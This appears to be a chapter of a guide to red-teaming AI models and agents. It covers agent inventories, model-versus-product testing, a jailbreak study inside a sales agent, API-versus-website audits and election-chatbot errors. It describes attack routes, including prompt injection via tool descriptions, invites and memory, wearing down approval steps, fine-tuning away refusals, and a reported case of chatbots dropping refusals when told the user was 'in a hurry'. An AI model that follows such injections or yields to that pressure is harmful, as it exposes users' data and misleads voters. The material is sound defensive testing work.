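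In terms of the formula, the institute measured *h* with the obstacles to *p* removed, and OpenAI has figures for *p*. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share Astra didn't refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. Anyone who tracked only attack success rates would have seen an improvement between the two models, but might have kept an old note saying that the model couldn't break into a well-protected network alone, which would have been wrong.

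Such notes are going out of date faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. A judgment made a year ago understates that length by a factor of nearly three at the slower pace and nearly six at the faster one.

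Using a weaker model gives some extra time, but perhaps not much. In 2025, open models trailed the leading ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and AISI has since measured a narrower gap. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the leading models' most recent jumps.

When a team skips a test because the system can't do something, it should record the missing ability, how someone checked for it, which version they checked and what change would require checking again. A team that moves from a weak model to a strong one and only reruns its old attacks may find no failures and still miss attacks that work on the new model. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model in the competition and tried them on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but participants had found 44 other attacks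 that did. Those 44 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

### Taking stock of an agent

What an agent can do depends on its access as well as its knowledge and skill. A weak model that can issue refunds may cause more damage than a strong one that can only write text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. These categories are a good outline for an inventory of what the agent is allowed to do, but a tester also needs to know what it can do without permission.

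Microsoft's red team spent a year attacking agents in actual use and then revised its list of the ways they fail. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, adds seven categories:

- tampered components from outside suppliers
- instructions that quietly redirect the agent's goal
- agents that claim a false identity or false permissions to other agents
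- misleading images or hidden text aimed at agents that operate a screen
- material planted early in a session that skews later decisions
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the agent's own tools and design

The last of these matters most for an inventory. In many of the team's most damaging attacks, the attacker first had to learn how the system was built, and often just asking was enough. Microsoft gives no counts, so we don't know how often this worked. A tester can still start the inventory by asking the agent how it is built, and if it gives a stranger a full answer, that is already a finding.

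A team can take stock in seven steps.

1. List the tools. Include plugins, the written descriptions that tell the model what each tool is for, and any prompt templates. Microsoft advises treating tool descriptions as code, because someone who rewrites one can change what the agent does without touching the software.
2. List the permissions. For each tool, record whose account it uses, what it can change, whether anyone can undo the change and whether a person has to approve it. Getting round human approval was the failure that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently, for example by wearing people down with requests, so check that the approval step appears every time.
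3. List what the agent remembers between sessions, and who or what can add to it. A single successful injection can plant an instruction that the agent follows for weeks.
4. List the data it reads, and mark every source that an outsider can write to.
5. Compare this declared list with what the agent can actually do. Ask it what tools it has, try a harmless action with each one, try a few actions that should be impossible, and read the logs rather than trusting the agent's account.
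6. Check the model for the particular skills that the planned attacks need, such as reading an encoding or keeping track of a very long document.
7. Repeat the relevant steps after any change of model, tool or permission.

Suppose a team does this for the email assistant from the earlier example. The table shows what it might find.

| | Declared | Found | Effect on the test plan |
|---|---|---|---|
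| Tools | Search and summarise email | A calendar plugin left over from a pilot | Strangers can also hide instructions in meeting invitations |
| Permissions | Read only | The email connection can also send | Hidden text might make the assistant forward messages, with no click by the user |
| Memory | None between sessions | It stores users' "preferences" | One malicious email could distort every later summary |
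| Data | The user's own inbox | Shared team mailboxes too | A leak could expose colleagues who never used the assistant |

The permission to send email changes the plan most. In the original plan, the scammer needed the user to click a link, so the team could count on link-stripping and the browser's block list as further defences. If the assistant can send email itself, neither defence would stop the attack.

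The inventory can become wrong without anyone at the company noticing, because an outside supplier may update a tool's description overnight and the agent will read the new text the next morning. Microsoft recommends pinning the version of every external tool definition and monitoring for changes. The red team can then test again when a definition changes instead of waiting for the product's next release.

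## Choosing whether to test the model, the product or both

The inventory for the email assistant covered both the model's skills and the product's permissions. Few teams have time to test both thoroughly, and researchers disagree about which deserves more effort.

### The case for products

A phishing email and a manager's reminder might use identical wording to tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to click a link. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the malicious part of the attack is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email cannot access. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous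 web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still accurately summarise a news story for someone who planned to add misleading context later. In both cases the attacker gives the model only the harmless part of the job. The argument is weaker for an agent asked to run a whole scam, since it would have to build the fake page as well as write the email. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection.

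They still want red teams to test models. They think people can always misuse a model, so a red team should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds a powerful attack with its own model may have to admit that it is releasing something it can't stop people from misusing. AISI's trials on a simulated company network come close to what they asked for.

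Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) also want red teamers to focus less on the bare model. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, they recommend testing against a *product safety specification*, a written account of what a particular product may and may not do. Testers need this specification to know what counts as a failure, because a tool that helps novelists brainstorm might allow violent scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse.

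The Scale AI team also wants tests to cover the *deployment setting*, which means the users, data, monitoring and staff around a product. An attack that needs thousands of suspicious queries may work in a laboratory but fail against a company that notices them and bans the account.

A specification can leave out a harm that its writers would rather not discuss. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI note that a company may profit from an AI that is addictive to talk to, even if this is unhealthy for some vulnerable users. A separate list of impacts, written from the users' perspective, helps catch these omissions.

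Sometimes the model has nothing to do with the failure. The video-processing application, for example, used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's team found the flaw by scanning the services behind the application and then sending it a specially made playlist file. Prompting the model would not have revealed the flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment where it could no longer reach the network.

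Other attacks need both the model and the software around it. In one operation, Microsoft's team used prompt injections in a less widely used language to find out which internal functions an application had. It then used a hidden injection to get a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. The attack relied on both the model following the injections and the functions in the application, so testing either part alone would have missed it.

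### The case for models

A lab that sells access to a general-purpose model can't write a specification for every product its customers will build, but it can test the model for failures likely to recur across those products. One fix to the model may then protect all of them. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI accept that a jailbreak based on a general principle can work against many products.

Testing the model matters even more when a developer releases its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the product's filters, monitoring or account bans. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. The Scale AI team says a few rounds of this are generally enough to break the model's safeguards. Testing whether the released model refuses harmful requests therefore reveals little about what a hostile user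 could get from it. The red team should also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, then test what it can do.

Some outputs are harmful in any product. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions to their rule for AI-generated child sexual abuse material and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make its model refuse all nudity, whereas refusing all email would be hard to justify. So when a model can't tell good uses from bad, the case for refusal depends on how much legitimate use it would block. They think refusal would block too much in biology, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask about is ordinary synthetic biology.

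Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. He thinks choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that red teaming models isn't useless. They seem to differ mostly over how many exceptions there are.

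Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming both the model and the whole system. They would red team the system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Tests of a finished model or product come too late for that question.

The EU's AI Act also separates models from uses. The provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must evaluate the model itself, including by adversarial testing. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The system's provider must identify the risks of that purpose and of foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics chosen beforehand. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a thoroughly tested model must therefore still test the tool.

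### The same attacks on a model and inside an agent

The choice would matter less if results for a model carried over to products. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this by attacking GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, alone and then inside an agent. They drew 50 harmful aims at random from HarmBench, a public set of test cases, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. Another model then made up to four attempts at each aim, rewriting its prompt in response to the replies, and succeeded on 15 of the 38 (39%). An attempt counted as a success only if a judging model gave the answer the highest rating for harm.

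The agent was a sales analyst for an online shop, built from six smaller agents. It took 29 steps to answer four user queries, each a separate call to the model. Wicaksono and colleagues inserted the 15 successful prompts into the recorded context of each step. Two of the 15 (13%) worked at the most resistant step, and 13 (87%) worked at the most vulnerable one. Chance would produce some of that spread, but probably not all of it. Prompts inserted as messages from the user worked 57% of the time on average.

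The 39% for the model and the 57% for the agent are shares of different totals, so we can't compare them directly to judge which was easier to attack. The 39% is a share of all 38 aims, while the 57% is a share of the 15 prompts that had already worked on the model alone. On those 15, attacks on the model had a 100% success rate by definition. If the other 23 aims count as failures for the agent too, its rate falls to about 22% of all 38, and the agent looks safer than the model. A fair comparison would send the same 15 prompts to the model several more times, because some of them may have worked the first time by luck.

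Wicaksono and colleagues also report "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, where an attack works inside the agent but not on the model alone. They took 15 of the 23 aims that had failed against the model and tried each one up to five times at each of the 29 steps. The average success rate was 46% at steps where the agent called a tool and 37% at the others.

More attempts could account for much of this. The attacker had four tries per aim against the model, and up to 145 against the agent. Luck could even explain the results at a single step. Suppose that all 38 aims were equally hard and that every attempt had the same independent chance *q* of success. The result for the model alone then gives

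1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.39, so *q* ≈ 0.12

and five fresh attempts on the model would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 0.47

even for aims that had failed before. That is about the rate at the tool-calling steps. Some aims were surely harder than others, so the real figure for the model alone would be lower. The experiment had no control that gave the model the same number of attempts, so we can't tell how much lower.

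A follow-up test suggests that luck played a part in the attacks' success. When the researchers retried successful prompts in the same steps, the prompts were typically 50% to 80% less effective. The strongest result is therefore the variation between steps, so a team can't assume a jailbreak will work equally well throughout an agent. This fits Microsoft's 2026 warning that tests of a model alone can miss failures in agents. But because the judge scored text and the attacks' aims came from a general list, the experiment doesn't show whether the sales agent would leak customer data or change an order.

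### How the route to a model changes the results

An API lets testers send thousands of prompts automatically, but most people use a chat website, which may add its own instructions, filters and search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, using 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. The researchers asked each question three times through the API and three times on the ChatGPT website while logged out, then repeated this with web search on, collecting 4,812 responses.

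| Share of correct answers | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between the routes were small, didn't always favour the same one, and were statistically significant only on SafetyBench. Turning on search made a bigger difference on that benchmark, cutting the API's accuracy by about eight points.

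Some of the disagreement between the API and the website is ordinary randomness, so Encarnación and colleagues also compared repeated runs on the same route. On SafetyBench without search, two API runs gave different answers 4.3% of the time, and two website runs did so 8.2% of the time. An API run and a website run disagreed 10.3% of the time, so the route itself had some effect. The sources differed far more, with only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appearing in both the API's and the website's answers when search was on.

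The audit provides less evidence about refusals, since only six responses were refusals. It also used exam-style questions rather than attacks. It suggests that an API test gives a fair idea of how often the chat product picks the right option but is a poor guide to which sources its users will see.

Prompts sent through an API may never reach the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) sent 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages to each of 14 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores of 1.00 because moderation filters in their APIs blocked every prompt before the model processed it. The other 12 models scored between 0.17 and 0.89. The perfect scores are evidence about the filters, not about how either model would behave if a prompt got through. Since every prompt was harmful, a filter that also blocked harmless requests would have scored just as well.

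The route also came into dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study that Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned on seven chatbots and AI search services. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

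McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

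The objection was reasonable in principle. Testers who put election questions to five models through developer interfaces in 2024 had warned in the Las Vegas Sun that the answers don't always match those on the chatbots' websites. Some of Anthropic's safeguards also lie outside the model. Tech Policy Press reports that the company uses banners and draws on Democracy Works, an outside source of voting information. A website banner won't appear in the text an API returns. It might keep a voter from missing a deadline that Claude got wrong, but it wouldn't correct Claude's answer.

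The nonprofit's reply answers the objection if its comparison was big enough, but neither side's statement, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, includes error rates for the API and the website. A small test could settle the question. If Claude's true error rate were one in three through the API and half that on the website, about 105 questions on each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The testers would have to ask the same questions on the same days, and check the banners as well as the answers.

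NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots suggested candidates to vote for. They had all refused at first, and NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a September sample. Both sides may be right, because the companies were addressing how often the failure happens, while NPR was testing whether it could happen at all.

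How often users raise a topic can change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put elections and voting at 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai during one week before the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at more than 5% on Election Day. An error rate on this topic that looked tolerable in the earlier week would have affected about ten times the share of conversations on Election Day, when errors mattered most.

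### What to test in each case

Most products have more than one safeguard, such as a model trained to refuse and a filter that checks its answers. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI advise testing safeguards separately as well as in conditions that resemble real use. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of attacks and the filter misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the model and the filter miss the same attacks, 10% get through and the filter adds no protection. Only testing both together can show which is the case. But a team that runs only the combined test won't know how much protection is left when an attacker finds a way round the filter.

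The write-up should also state how the test differed from real use, including the access route, which filters and tools were on, and whether anyone was watching for suspicious accounts. The table gives a starting point for five common cases.

| Case | Test the model for | Test the product for | State in the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Dangerous knowledge and skills, both as released and after fine-tuning away the refusals | Failures in a few likely uses, without counting on filters that a downloader can leave out | How much fine-tuning the testers did, and what a well-funded attacker could add |
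| Model sold through an API | Harms that are serious in any use, and jailbreaks likely to work across many products | Attacks that get past the API's filters, with a second round on the model with filters off | Which prompts the filters blocked, and whether monitoring would have stopped the testers |
| Chat product | What it says when the filters fail | Long conversations on the website or app, with the usual search and memory, by testers acting as ordinary and hostile users | Any use of an API instead, whether testers logged in, and the dates and number of runs |
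| Agent with tools | The skills that the planned attacks need | Injections wherever outsiders can write, misuse of permissions, skipped approvals and flaws in ordinary software | Which tools and data were simulated, and which steps the testers could reach that an outsider couldn't |
| Product whose model has been replaced | Abilities whose absence had justified skipping a test, and any change in refusals | Old attacks, new attacks written for the new model, and every safeguard again, separately and together | Which results come from the old model |
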